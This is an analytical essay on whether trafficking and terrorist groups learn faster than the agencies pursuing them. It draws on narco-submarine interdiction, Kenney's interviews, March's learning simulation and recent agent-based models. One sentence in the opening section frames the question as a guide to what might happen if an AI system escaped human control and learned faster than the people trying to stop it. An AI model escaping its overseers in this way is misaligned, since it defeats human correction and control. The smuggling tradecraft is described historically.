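# How fast trafficking and terrorist groups learn compared with the agencies that pursue them

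## What it means for a criminal group or a police agency to learn

Drug traffickers and terrorist groups change their methods after arrests, seizures and failed attacks, and the agencies pursuing them adapt in response. The political scientist Michael Kenney calls this competitive adaptation in *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), which compares Colombian smuggling enterprises, terrorist networks and the law enforcement agencies that try to dismantle them.

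Cocaine smuggling by sea shows how criminal groups learn. Until the 1990s smugglers heading for the United States preferred speedboats. When better radar made speedboats easier to catch, some smugglers switched to semi-submersibles, homemade wood and fiberglass craft that ride with little more than a pilothouse above the water. The US Coast Guard and its partners caught their first one off Costa Rica in November 2006, with three tons of cocaine aboard, according to Defense Media Network's *Twilight of the Semi-submersible?*. For the next two years, when a boarding team came close, crews opened the flood valves and jumped into the sea. The Coast Guard then had to rescue them and, because the evidence had sunk, send them home without charge.

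In September 2008 boarding teams seized two semi-submersibles by stealth, before the crews could sink them. Within a month the United States enacted the *Drug Trafficking Vessel Interdiction Act of 2008*, which made it a crime to run a stateless semi-submersible in international waters with intent to evade detection. Prosecutors could then bring a case without recovering the cocaine. By April 2009 US authorities had arrested twelve people under the act, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. moves to sink the Pacific cocaine trade* (2009).

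Smugglers have continued to change their vessels. In July 2010 Ecuadorian police and soldiers found a true submarine in the jungle. In July 2025 the Colombian navy seized an empty semi-submersible that had no crew and was probably on a trial run (CBS News, *Drone "narco sub," equipped with Starlink antenna, seized for the first time*). Smugglers also still use older methods. On November 12, 2026 a French frigate stopped a semi-submersible in the Atlantic, which sank in less than three minutes with several tons of cocaine (Naval News, *French Navy Intercepts Narco Sub for First Time in Atlantic*, 2026). Five days later French forces stopped another and arrested its crew, although they found no drugs. The prosecutor cited the vessel's location, its missing flag, its clandestine nature and items found aboard (The Straits Times, *France’s navy intercepts semi-submersible suspected of drug trafficking*,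 2026).

A common claim holds that loose, flat networks learn faster than bureaucracies because their members pass information directly to one another and act on it, while in a bureaucracy it has to go up to a central office and back down. The international relations scholars Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones dispute this view in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008). They think its supporters borrowed too quickly from research on legal firms, which do not have to hide. Critics who share their view say that secrecy, poor record-keeping and the capture of skilled members make illicit groups bad learners. People have recently begun to use the question as a guide to what might happen if an AI system escaped human control and learned faster than the people trying to stop it.

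### Networks, hierarchies and mixtures

An illicit network is a criminal or terrorist group whose members or cells cooperate through personal ties, with little or no central command. A hierarchy is an organization with a chain of command, formal rules and an authority that settles disputes. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones follow the organizational scholars Joel Podolny and Karen Page in distinguishing the two by whether a legitimate authority can settle disputes. People in a network deal with one another repeatedly but have no such authority above them, so they have to rely on trust and reputation.

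Networks also differ in shape. In a chain, goods and messages pass along a line of contacts. In a wheel, everyone goes through one central person. In an all-channel network, everyone is in touch with everyone else. The argument that networks learn faster because information flows freely fits the all-channel network best, but criminal and terrorist networks are mostly chains or wheels. A wheel sends everything through one point, much as a bureaucracy does.

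Most groups mix the two forms. Between 1996 and 2001, al-Qaeda had a consultative council in Afghanistan that picked proposals from below and developed them from the top down, while separate cells carried them out. The police side is also mixed. The Coast Guard is a hierarchy, but it hunts semi-submersibles with the US Navy, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the navies of Colombia and Ecuador, and no single commander can give orders to all of them.

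A smuggling ring and a police agency therefore differ in more than structure. The ring also operates in secret and ignores the law. Smugglers could redesign a boat without asking anyone, but the government's response to scuttling had to pass both houses of Congress. If the ring learns faster, its flat structure may not be the reason.

### One lost boat, four steps

For both criminal groups and police agencies, learning is more than change. In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study of five groups that had used terrorism, Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, count a change as learning only if it lasts, helps the group, and involves deliberate action by someone in the group at some point. They consider knowledge to belong to the organization only once the group no longer depends on particular individuals to use it.

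Organizational learning is a change in how a group works that comes from experience or information and outlasts the people who first learned it. This definition is slightly broader than RAND's, which leaves out changes that do harm. Here, a trafficking ring that draws the wrong lesson from a seizure and sticks to it for years has still learned.

RAND divides learning into four steps: acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. The order can vary. The hypothetical case of a ring that loses a semi-submersible a hundred miles out at sea shows where each side has trouble.

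When the authorities seize a smuggling boat and arrest its crew, the ring's organizers know only that the boat never arrived, plus whatever a lawyer or a newspaper can tell them. They have to guess at the cause. Perhaps an aircraft detected the heat of the exhaust, an informer gave away the departure date, or a patrol ship got lucky. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the organizers may well rebuild the exhaust when they should be looking for the informer. They then have to tell the boatbuilder and the next crew what they decided, and the police could intercept any of those messages. The ring also has to store the lesson, often only in the builder's memory, though a careful builder leaves a mold or a drawing that someone else could copy.

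The police agency acquires much more information. It has a crew to question, its own radar and flight records and, if the boarding party was fast enough, the boat. Its analysts can interpret the find by comparing it with earlier ones. Distribution is probably its weak point, since the lesson has to reach other ships, other agencies and foreign governments. It stores lessons well, in manuals, training courses and sometimes a statute. The semi-submersible case shows all of these steps working. A Coast Guard captain told Defense Media Network that video from the two seizures of September 2008 finally got the new law passed, and a lieutenant said that every craft they found helped them refine their search.

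When a smuggling boat gets through, the ring learns that its method works, but the agency, which never saw the boat, learns almost nothing. The American admiral in charge of the hunt estimated that about 60 semi-submersibles delivered their cargo in 2008, against 11 caught in international waters. By that estimate, the smugglers had more than five successes to learn from for every capture the police could study.

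Uncrewed boats give smugglers a further advantage. RUSI's *Uncrewed and Under the Radar* (2025), by two Colombian naval commanders and a British analyst, notes that an intercepted uncrewed vessel leaves no witness to say where it came from or who sent it. The design protects smugglers from arrest and also deprives the police of the best material they have to learn from.

### Manuals, know-how and experiments

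Some knowledge passes through the four steps easily and some hardly at all. Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), which draws on his fieldwork in Britain and Spain, uses two Greek words for these kinds of knowledge. Techne is technical knowledge that can be written down and taught step by step, such as the weapons-handling instructions in a training manual, which are the same in Pakistan and in Spain. Metis is practical know-how that people gain by doing, and it depends on the place and is hard to write down. Two of the September 11 hijackers had combat experience but lacked the metis they needed in southern California, where they struggled to rent an apartment.

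People get metis by practicing, and practice attracts attention. Kenney describes trainers who wait until the last day of a course to let students fire a weapon, which keeps the course hidden but leaves the students clumsy enough to make mistakes that an alert officer can spot. Police have metis too, such as a patrol officer's ability to notice when something is off in a familiar neighborhood. In *Maritime Interdiction in the War on Drugs in Colombia*, Javier Guerrero Castro (2016) traces some of the navy's new ways of intercepting boats partly to *malicia indígena*, a Colombian expression for local cunning, and partly to more formal kinds of learning.

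A group also has to divide its effort between trying new methods, which the organizational theorist James March called exploration, and getting better at using known ones, which he called exploitation. Traffickers explore when they send an empty, uncrewed boat on a trial run, and exploit when they reroute the exhaust of a familiar semi-submersible to hide it from infrared sensors. A group that explores too much ends up with half-finished ideas, but it can also exploit known methods for so long that it fails to adopt new ones.

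Calvert Jones suggests in *Al-Qaeda's Innovative Improvisers* (2006) that al-Qaeda drifted toward exploration after 2001, when it lost its Afghan camps. Its scattered cells had more freedom to try things but fewer ways to refine or remember them. For example, the planners of the 2003 Casablanca attack trained on weekend camping trips, and only one of the five simultaneous bombings they wanted caused mass casualties. Jones presents the argument as hypotheses drawn from research on firms, and a few badly run plots are too little evidence to settle it.

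### Three meanings of "faster"

"Learning faster" can refer to any of three things, and they need separate evidence.

Response time is how long one side takes to change its methods after the other side's move. The United States took 23 months to answer the semi-submersible, counting from the first one caught off Costa Rica to the new law. Police found the Ecuadorian submarine about 21 months after the law. The two intervals are similar, but neither measures response time precisely. The builders must have started on the submarine some time before the police found it, possibly before the law existed, and the Coast Guard had worked out how to board by stealth before Congress acted.

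Rate of improvement is how much better a group gets at its task with each further attempt. According to RUSI, earlier uncrewed craft could carry up to 200 kilograms of drugs for at most 50 kilometers. The one from July 2025 could carry an estimated 1,500 kilograms for 500 to 800 nautical miles. Nobody outside the trade knows how many attempts this improvement took, so outsiders can't calculate the gain per attempt. It is also unclear whether the same people were involved, since the earlier finds were on Colombia's Pacific side and near Cádiz in Spain.

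Retention is how much of what a group has learned survives the loss of members and the passage of time. Crews have retained the scuttling valve well. They were using it in 2006 and still using it in November 2026, after two decades of arrests.

One side can lead on one of these and trail on another, and a hypothetical example shows how much that matters. Suppose the police change their search method every eighteen months. After each change, a trafficking ring loses 50 percent of its boats until it adapts, and 10 percent from then on. A ring that adapts in one month loses, on average, (1 × 50 + 17 × 10) / 18, or about 12 percent of its boats.

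Now suppose the police arrest the one builder who understood the answer, and his successor needs six months to work it out again. The ring then loses half its boats for seven of the eighteen months, and its average loss rises to (7 × 50 + 11 × 10) / 18, or about 26 percent. A ring that needs four months to find the answer but keeps it in a drawing loses only about 19 percent. The first ring responds in one month, compared with eighteen for the police, but it is much worse at retaining what it learns, because the police still have their manual when an officer leaves. That poor retention leaves it worse off than the slower ring.

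### Getting better without learning

A whole trade can improve without any group in it learning anything. Suppose ten smuggling rings send out equal numbers of boats. Six careless rings lose half of theirs and four careful ones lose one in ten, so the average loss is 34 percent. If the police then break up all six careless rings and the other four carry on exactly as before, the average loss the next year is 10 percent. To a patrol crew, the smugglers would seem to have learned a great deal in twelve months.

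Trafficking rings can become more capable as a population through selection, because the weak ones get caught and police are left facing the stronger ones. This improvement stops once the careless rings are gone, and it reverses if new careless ones enter the trade. Figures for the trade as a whole cannot distinguish selection from learning, so a researcher has to follow the same ring over time and see whether it changes after a loss. Police agencies rarely close, so selection among agencies is a less likely explanation when one improves.

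Relocation can also be mistaken for learning. A ring that moves its boats from a patrolled coast to an unpatrolled one will lose fewer of them until the patrols follow, even if it keeps the same boats and crews. Semi-submersibles have spread widely in recent years. RUSI lists a first discovery in Europe in 2019, an empty one washed ashore in Sierra Leone in 2025, and others in the middle of the Pacific on their way to Australia and New Zealand. Woolston and Shuldiner (2025), in *Under the Radar*, connect a near-record number of interceptions in 2024 with deliveries to new markets. Some of this must involve learning, because crossing the Atlantic takes a more capable boat than the run from Colombia to Mexico. Some of it may be the old method on a new route, and seizure counts do not distinguish the two.

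Not every change is an improvement. In *Narcosubs*, Guerrero Castro notes that the Colombian navy captured its first electric narco-submarine one year, and that the only vessel it captured the next year looked like a step back. That could mean that the smugglers forgot something, that a poorer ring built the second boat, or that a simple boat was good enough for the job. More advanced boats may also have escaped capture.

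## Theory and simulation: should a flat network learn faster?

The argument that flat networks learn faster began with research on companies. In the 1980s and 1990s, sociologists and economists noticed that many firms had moved away from top-down management and were working loosely with subcontractors, research institutes and even competitors, an arrangement that suited markets where products went out of date quickly. In 1990 the sociologist Walter Powell described the network as a form of organization separate from both markets and hierarchies. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt applied the idea to terrorists, criminals and militants in *Networks and Netwars*, which RAND published in 2001. Around the same time, the slogan "it takes a network to fight a network" spread among academics and security officials.

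### The case for networks

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones reject most of the argument but explain it clearly. In their account, sending information through a central office takes time and loses detail, so the people at the center may never get a good picture of local conditions. Powell thought that members of a network also get better information, because people get the most useful kind from someone they have dealt with before and found reliable, and rarely through the formal chain of command.

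Supporters also expect a flat group to run more experiments. A hierarchy's equipment and routines tie its staff to particular ways of working, and anyone with a new idea needs permission from above. A cell that needs no permission can test the idea sooner. Members of a network can also easily add a contact with a skill they lack, or drop one who is no longer useful. With few buildings or machines to leave behind, they can move when the police get close.

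For example, a fishing captain in a smuggling ring might notice that a patrol ship has changed its route. He can phone the boatbuilder that evening, and they can try a different landing place on the next run. A coast guard officer who notices the new landing place may have to file a report, wait for an analyst to read it and persuade a commander to move a ship that other units also want. This argument suggests that the ring can respond faster, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will still be using the captain's discovery after he goes to prison.

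### What hiding costs

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones reply that illicit networks can't easily share what they know. In a group with no central directory, members struggle even to find out who knows something. They have to ask their contacts, who ask theirs, until someone has the answer or everyone gives up. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones point to Gnutella, an early file-sharing network with no central index, where searches were often far less efficient than on a system like Napster, which had one.

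For criminals the extra messages are also dangerous. Take a hypothetical ring of 50 cells in a chain, where a cell at one end needs to know how to beat a new sensor and one of the other 49 has the answer. The question passes through 25 links on average, and the answer comes back through the same 25. If the police intercept one message in a hundred, their chance of catching at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. With a directory the exchange might take two messages, and the risk would be about 2 percent, but the police could then find all 50 cells by capturing the directory.

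Many groups avoid this exposure by compartmentalizing, or keeping cells ignorant of one another so that one arrest does not expose the rest. As a result, cells often learn only from their own experience, as Kenney found among drug traffickers. Underground groups also tend to cut their members off from the outside world, which makes the members more loyal but less well informed.

The need for trust also limits recruitment. Members of an illicit network mostly take on relatives and old friends. In a sample of mujahideen that the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman studied, at least 75 percent had ties of family or friendship before they joined. A ring that needs a specialist, such as a sonar engineer, is unlikely to find one among its members' relatives and friends. Members also find it harder to drop a relative than a subcontractor.

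A flat group also has nobody whose job is to check and store lessons, and anything members write down can become evidence. Supporters say networks make up for this by passing on practical know-how from person to person. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones answer that police officers also learn on the job, from colleagues and informers, and get formal training as well. Terrorists can download bomb recipes, but these are often too imprecise to use without an expert teacher. A training camp solves that problem but gives their pursuers a target. Kenney accepts much of this evidence but still thinks networks learn better than bureaucracies, and he doubts that formal training gives narcotics officers a crucial advantage in the field.

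Most of these objections are about secrecy rather than flatness. A secret hierarchy would also have trouble sharing information, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones concede in a note about the CIA. They say a flat structure makes this problem worse because nobody can vouch for information or control who sees it. That seems right, but they don't measure how much worse. Their most persuasive point is that a network can't have all its advantages at once, since the open communication that helps members learn also makes them easier to catch.

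### Learning too fast

A simple simulation in March (1991), *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, gives a reason to doubt that a group learns better when its members share information freely. Both sides of this debate assume that it does.

Reality in the model is a list of 30 questions, each of which has a right answer of either 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs. On each question a person believes 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The organization also has a "code", which stands for its rules, manuals and received wisdom, and the code starts with no opinion on anything. Each round then has two steps:

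1. People learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's own, that person adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁. March calls this process socialization.
2. The code learns from people. It changes only in response to those who have more right answers than it does. On each question, let k be the number of these better-informed people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it. If k is positive, the code switches to their majority view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ.

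If nine better-informed people disagree with the code, four agree with it and p₂ is 0.1, then k is 5 and the chance of a switch is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If p₂ is 0.5, the chance is about 97 percent.

Eventually the people and the code agree on every question, whether or not they are right, and learning stops. Fast learners reach this point sooner but usually know less when they get there. The code is generally closer to the truth than the average person, so people who adopt it quickly improve at first, but they also give up correct minority opinions before the code can learn them. People who adopt it slowly keep those opinions longer. Final knowledge was by far the highest when the code learned quickly and people adopted it slowly.

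A loose network meets only half of that condition. Its cells do things their own way, so differences survive, but it has hardly any code. In March's results, when people are slow to adopt the code, the organization ends up knowing less if the code also learns slowly. A ring of independent smugglers might therefore contain plenty of good ideas that never spread. A police academy that drills every recruit in the same doctrine has the opposite problem, because the doctrine spreads but few differences survive.

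David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a related result in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). In their simulation, 100 people work on the same hard problem, which has many decent solutions that no small change can improve. In each round, people copy the best solution among their contacts if it beats their own. Otherwise they try a small change and keep it if it helps. When everyone is in touch with everyone else, scores rise quickly and then stall, because the whole group soon settles on the same decent solution. When people are in touch with only a few neighbors, scores rise more slowly but end up higher, because different parts of the group have time to pursue different ideas.

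Real people don't always behave this way. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts gave groups of 16 people a problem of this kind, and the better-connected groups did better.

Even if the simulations are right, the advantage of slow sharing depends on how long a good solution stays good. If the police change their methods every few months, traffickers may never have time to benefit from patience, and a quick, mediocre answer could be the best one available. Trying a bad idea also does no harm in either simulation, whereas a smuggler who tries one can lose the cargo and the crew. And nobody in March's model tests a belief. The code responds to the people who know more, but a ring that has just lost a boat has no such way of telling whose explanation is correct.

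### Arrests as staff turnover

March also replaced some people with newcomers who held random beliefs, and in some runs he changed the right answers from time to time. When the answers changed, an organization without turnover learned at first and then fell behind, because once everyone agreed, the code had nobody left to learn from. With moderate turnover it kept up. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but more of what they knew was new to the code.

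This result depends on conditions that an illicit group seldom meets. Taken literally, it means that the police could help a trafficking ring by arresting some of its members. That might be partly true when a ring has become set in its ways, and a young smuggler may well try things that an older one would dismiss.

The most important difference is that in the simulation the code survives when people leave, whereas a ring often loses what they learned. Arrests also differ from random departures, because detectives often go after the people a group can least afford to lose. The replacements may bring little variety, since they tend to be relatives and friends of the remaining members. In the simulation, turnover in a stable world improved the code mainly when socialization was fast, which fits a militant organization with a training camp and a strict doctrine better than a loose set of smugglers.

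### Simulations with police in them

March's organization has no opponent, but three more recent simulations add one. All three are agent-based models, in which researchers give each simulated person or group a few rules and watch what happens when they interact.

*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) models cocaine shipments through Central America from 2001 to 2014. In the model, two competing trafficking organizations coordinate the local transporters who move the drugs, and a single police force decides which routes to patrol.

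Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees studied Dutch criminal networks in *The Paradox of Intervention* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, December 2025). They fitted their model to police intelligence on 295 people and the 603 links between them.

*Opportunistic Organization of Illicit Supply Chains* (van der Zwet, Barros and colleagues, 2025) presents the third model, which is more abstract. Forty people try to set up a multi-step supply chain while the police remove some of them.

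| Model | What the criminals can change | How quickly | Can they forget? | Do the police adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magliocca and colleagues | Routes, and which locations to use | Monthly, with a preset learning rate | No. In the baseline, old seizures count as much as new ones | Yes, monthly. Patrols go where past seizures were large |
| van Elteren and colleagues | Whether to take part in crime, and whom to work with | At every step, with a preset balance between the two kinds of change | They have no memory and weigh only current gains and risks | No. The researchers intervene at one moment |
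| van der Zwet and colleagues | Their job in the chain and their trading partners | A preset chance of 33, 66 or 100 percent at each step | They have no memory. An arrest destroys the person's links | No. The police follow a fixed rule |

The Central American model is the most informative about flat networks, because Magliocca and colleagues ran it both with and without the coordinating organizations. Without them, each transporter knew only about seizures that affected it or its direct neighbors. Transporters stuck to places that looked good locally and never moved into remote areas such as Gracias a Dios in Honduras, although US records show cocaine passing through there. With coordinators, who could see losses across the whole network, the trade shifted south over the years much as the real one did. In this model, traffickers adapt better with some central direction. The evidence is limited,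 though, because the team tuned the model on records from some of the same areas it used to check the results.

When the researchers gave the police more capacity, the police seized a larger volume of cocaine. But the total value of the seizures did not rise significantly above the baseline, and the number of active trafficking locations did not fall. Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction itself spreads the trade into new areas. They note that the area through which traffickers move cocaine toward the United States grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017.

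The simulated transporters learn only which routes are dangerous. In the baseline, a transporter estimates the risk on a route as (number of seizures + 2) / (number of months + 2.5). After a year without a seizure the estimate is 2 / 14.5, or about 14 percent, and a seizure in the following month raises it to about 19 percent. After ten years without a seizure the estimate is 1.6 percent, and a seizure raises it only to 2.4 percent. An experienced transporter therefore reacts much less to a seizure than a newer one does. The model can give older months less weight, but the baseline does not. The police in the model seize cargo but never arrest anyone, so the traffickers never lose what they have learned.

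### More crime, less visibility

People in the Dutch model earn money from crime only if they can form a group that covers every necessary role, such as transport, logistics and management. Each person's risk grows with the number of groups they could belong to, because well-connected people are easier to notice. Van Elteren and colleagues tested several kinds of police intervention, including arresting people, which cut them off from the network, and turning them into informants.

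Some of these interventions increased the share of people who were active in crime while reducing the number of links between them. The researchers call this "criminal opacity amplification", because the police would face more crime and see less of it. Many networks instead returned to their previous state, and some interventions reduced crime. Arresting the people who connected otherwise distant parts of the network was among the most effective interventions, although the effect tended to wear off.

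The study offers a possible explanation for why criminal networks keep operating after major crackdowns, although the University of Amsterdam announced it as showing why they do. The researchers fitted the model to a single map of links, not to a network before and after a crackdown, and assumed that everyone on the map was an active criminal. After each intervention, they also changed the rules so that people could look for partners only among their contacts and their contacts' contacts, to represent greater caution. Some of the loss of visibility may come from this rule rather than from anything the simulated criminals worked out for themselves.

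*Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2024) presents an earlier model by the same team, in which a group can recover from arrests without learning. The links between people never change, and each person decides only whether to take part in crime, which is worthwhile if enough of their contacts do the same. As long as enough members remain after the arrests, crime is still worthwhile for the people around them, and the empty places fill up again. In one example, an established criminal group survived until the cost of crime reached about 56 percent of the benefit. Once the group had collapsed, a modest drop in the cost did not bring it back. Because groups in the model can recover without anyone remembering or discovering anything, a quick recovery after a wave of arrests is weak evidence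 that a real group has learned.

### Where the speed comes from

The supply chain model by van der Zwet and colleagues deals most directly with speed. It compares people who share information in pairs with people who share it in groups. Both ended up moving similar quantities of goods, but groups got there faster only when people had frequent chances to act. This qualifies the case for networks, since criminals try to avoid frequent contact.

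The researchers also conclude that interventions must outpace the network's ability to adapt to do lasting damage. This is plausible, but they set both speeds themselves. In a run of 40 steps, the police remove 10 people at the lower intensity and 20 at the higher one. In that time, each person gets between about 13 and 40 turns to look for a better job or a better partner. The steps do not correspond to days or months, so the model gives no basis for judging which of these settings is realistic. The researchers also assume that a newcomer replaces every person the police remove. They cite studies of drug networks that filled gaps quickly, but acknowledge that the timing may vary from one market to another.

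The other two models have the same limitation. Van Elteren and colleagues assumed that people change their contacts about as often as they change their minds about crime. Magliocca and colleagues tied their model's steps to calendar time, but let both traffickers and police react every month. Real police may well redirect patrols that quickly, but a change in the law, like the one against semi-submersibles, takes much longer. A researcher could give the two sides different response times to see how much a lead affects the outcome, but would still need to observe real traffickers and police to measure that lead.

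## Interviews with traffickers, drug agents and militants

Michael Kenney's interviews are the main first-hand evidence on how the two sides learn. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones doubt his view that networks have the advantage, but they single out his book *From Pablo to Osama* as one of the few works that compare illicit networks with the agencies pursuing them.

By the late 1990s the authorities had captured or killed the best-known leaders of Colombia's Medellín and Cali trafficking organizations. Yet the US government estimated that the country's cocaine output had grown from 35 metric tons in 1987 to 165 in 1998. Some of that growth came from coca farming that had moved in from Peru and Bolivia, but the trade had clearly survived. Other writers blamed its survival on a shortage of government money, or on corruption that weakened the will to act, and paid little attention to the traffickers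 themselves. Kenney (1999), in *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, found these explanations incomplete and argued that trafficking groups respond to experience, store what they learn in routines and shared memory, and keep the changes that work.

A later version in Spanish, *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, has most of the detail. Kenney interviewed US and Colombian officials for it in 1997 and 2000, and used press reports and the memoir of a smuggler turned informant. Kenney also interviewed former traffickers for the 2007 book.

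### Cocaine floats

Max Mermelstein was an American smuggler who coordinated shipments for the Medellín organization in the early 1980s. Late in 1981 the US Air Force and customs agents chased one of his planes for several hours and forced it to land in Tampa, Florida. The pilots had already thrown the cocaine into the Gulf of Mexico, so the authorities eventually let them go. Mermelstein then had to explain a loss of several million dollars to his boss, Jorge Luis Ochoa.

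According to Mermelstein, Ochoa decided never to send another flight to Florida in December. Mermelstein had noticed, more usefully, that the cocaine floated, so planes could drop it at sea for boats to collect. His team practiced with packages of flour until they had a wrapping that survived the fall. They then taught the method to the packers in Colombia, who needed several more expensive attempts to get it right.

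The December rule may have been pointless, since Ochoa drew it from a single lost plane, but the airdrops worked. US authorities arrested Mermelstein in 1985, but the Medellín organization went on using his method and other groups took it up. Kenney could not find out how it reached them. He thinks traffickers with ties to Mermelstein's group probably passed it on by word of mouth.

Mermelstein wrote the memoir with two journalists after he had begun testifying for the government, and it portrays him rather favorably. His account of the airdrops is more believable than his account of the conversation with Ochoa.

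### Files, lawyers and a prison cell

The Cali organization kept many records, although critics say that illicit groups keep poor ones. When the Colombian authorities arrested its chief accountant in 1994, they found computer files on hundreds of accounts. In the prison cell of Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, one of the organization's leaders, police later found a 17-page guide to organizing a drug flight. A US official told Kenney about another manual, for people who ran stash houses in the United States. It advised them to live like a dull suburban couple, mowing the lawn and going to the movies on Thursdays.

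The organization also studied its opponents. It paid officials for information and had taxi drivers report suspicious police movements. Its leaders had lawyers in the United States read court cases to learn how agents had found shipments and caught the people handling them. Prosecutors have to show in open court how they got their evidence, so each trial revealed some police methods to the traffickers. After Operation Green Ice, a two-year investigation of a Colombian and Sicilian cocaine network that ended in many arrests, the Cali leaders set up a jointly funded counterintelligence unit staffed with financial experts and people with police experience.

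The organization kept a list of the license plates and vehicles of the special police unit hunting it, but the unit's retired commander told Kenney that the list came too late to be useful. The files were also dangerous to keep. When police captured Rodríguez Orejuela, they found records of years of payments to influential Colombians, which strengthened an investigation that sent several politicians to prison.

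### Ten large organizations become hundreds of small ones

At their height, about ten core organizations supplied roughly 60 percent of the cocaine reaching the US and European markets, by one economist's estimate. Each had 100 to 200 full-time employees and relied on many smaller contractors. After the arrests of the 1990s, several hundred small groups took their place. Many had 10 to 15 members and handled a single stage, such as refining cocaine or moving it within Colombia. Former middle managers from Medellín and Cali ran some of these groups, so Kenney thinks the older organizations' know-how was scattered but not lost.

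Kenney thinks the traffickers learned from their losses to break up into smaller groups. Police intelligence officers told him that the survivors had concluded that the old organizations were too big and their leaders too visible. The new groups also left the riskiest part of the business, shipping drugs into the United States, to Mexican groups, and accepted lower profits. Kenney calls this double-loop learning, a term from the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, because the traffickers changed their goals as well as their methods, putting safety ahead of profit. Switching to airdrops was single-loop learning, because only the method changed. RUSI's *How the Weak Won the War on Drugs* also treats fragmentation as a defensive response to pressure from the state.

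Selection would produce much the same result, though, because if police remove the ten biggest organizations, small ones will be left even if nobody has learned anything. A middle manager whose bosses are in prison may also go into business for himself simply because he needs an income. The retreat from shipping to the United States is better evidence of a deliberate choice, since it came after Colombia had begun extraditing traffickers again. But Kenney's evidence for what the traffickers were thinking comes mainly from the police.

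He also argues that the small groups learned faster than the large ones had, partly because they had only two or three levels of command. Members also share information by talking, which is quicker than writing it down. Because a mistake can destroy a group, its members have a strong incentive to correct mistakes quickly.

This is a reasonable inference from research on organizations, but Kenney's best examples of learning come from the large ones. Medellín's smugglers had a boss who could absorb a loss of millions and let them experiment. Cali had lawyers, accountants and a counterintelligence budget. To produce heroin, growers linked to Cali tried different poppy varieties at different altitudes, and the organization hired refiners from Mexico and East Asia. A ring of a dozen people could hardly have done this. Kenney's examples show that traffickers can learn, but not that the small groups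 learned faster.

In the Spanish article, Kenney describes core organizations with a vertical chain of command. By the time of the book, according to a review by Romero Cevallos (2010), he had come to see the big, tightly run cartel as largely a myth that officials spread partly to win public support and resources. He thought most trafficking groups had been small and decentralized, and had worked together when they needed a service or a specialist. If that is right, the break-up of the 1990s was a smaller change than it seemed, and a network managed to build the Cali counterintelligence unit.

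### How much the drug agents could learn

Smuggling routes are an example of competitive adaptation. Traffickers flew small planes to Florida in the 1970s. As the authorities gradually noticed and increased their surveillance, traffickers moved to airdrops and to routes through Mexico and Central America. The authorities then had to adapt again. Kenney adds that traffickers sometimes changed routes before suffering a loss, because a new one looked promising.

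Drug agents learn a great deal from the people and papers they capture. Mermelstein's testimony helped convict several of his former colleagues, and the Cali ledgers gave investigators years of the organization's history at once. Agencies also have more money and force than traffickers, and they can collect lessons and share them widely without fear of arrest. But traffickers have several advantages of their own, according to Romero Cevallos's summary of Kenney. They choose when and where to act. They need less information, because a smuggler only has to find one gap in the patrols, while the police have to work out which of many routes he will use. Their decisions pass through fewer people, and no law or procedure slows them down. Kenney judged that these advantages outweighed those of the agencies.

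His most important reservation is that compartmentalized cells often learn only from their own experience. Suppose a group has 20 cells that never share information, and the police find a new way of detecting shipments. The police could use it successfully up to 20 times, once against each cell, even if every cell reacts quickly. By contrast, a police agency that learned about a new smuggling method in Miami could tell its other offices the same week.

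Romero Cevallos thinks Kenney gave too little weight to human rights violations by governments fighting terrorism, and that the law restrains these agencies less in practice than his argument implies. The difference in legal restraint between traffickers and their pursuers has narrowed further since then. According to Brian Michael Jenkins in CTC Sentinel (2026), the United States added six Mexican cartels and two other criminal groups to its list of foreign terrorist organizations in 2025, and two more Mexican groups in 2026. Since September 2025, US forces have been sinking suspected drug boats that the Coast Guard would once have boarded.

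The US government credits these strikes with cutting maritime drug smuggling by more than 90 percent. They may also make it harder for the agencies to learn, because a sunken boat leaves investigators no crew to question and little to examine. Jenkins reports that some European allies have cut back on sharing intelligence because of the strikes, which weakens one of the agencies' main advantages.

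### Practice attracts the police

Kenney reached a different conclusion about Islamist militants. He spent five months in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. He also read court documents from both countries.

*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* argues that militants can get techne, or technical knowledge, almost anywhere, including from a website, a farmhouse outside Madrid or a camp in Pakistan. Metis, the practical skill that comes from experience, is harder to acquire and seldom carries over from one setting to another. Fighting in Bosnia, for example, does little to prepare a person for living secretly in a Western city.

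Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, applies the same argument to online training. He concludes that the Internet spreads instructions and ideology well but passes on experience poorly, and suggests that al-Qaeda made little use of online training because it was of little value. Encrypted messaging apps have since become common, and an experienced bomb-maker can now answer a novice's questions from another country, so this limit may have weakened.

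Militants who need practice risk being discovered while they practice. If the police notice one practice session in twenty, a cell that holds ten sessions has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, chance of discovery. If the police notice one in ten, the cell reaches about the same risk after five sessions, so doubling the detection rate roughly halves the number of sessions a cell can hold at a given risk.

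In the September 11 plot, al-Qaeda got around the problem by choosing people who already had the right metis instead of teaching it. It first intended Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, the two hijackers who struggled in southern California, to be pilots, but they found English and flight training even harder than renting an apartment. It then gave the pilots' roles to Mohamed Atta and two others who had lived in Germany for years and knew how to get by in the West.

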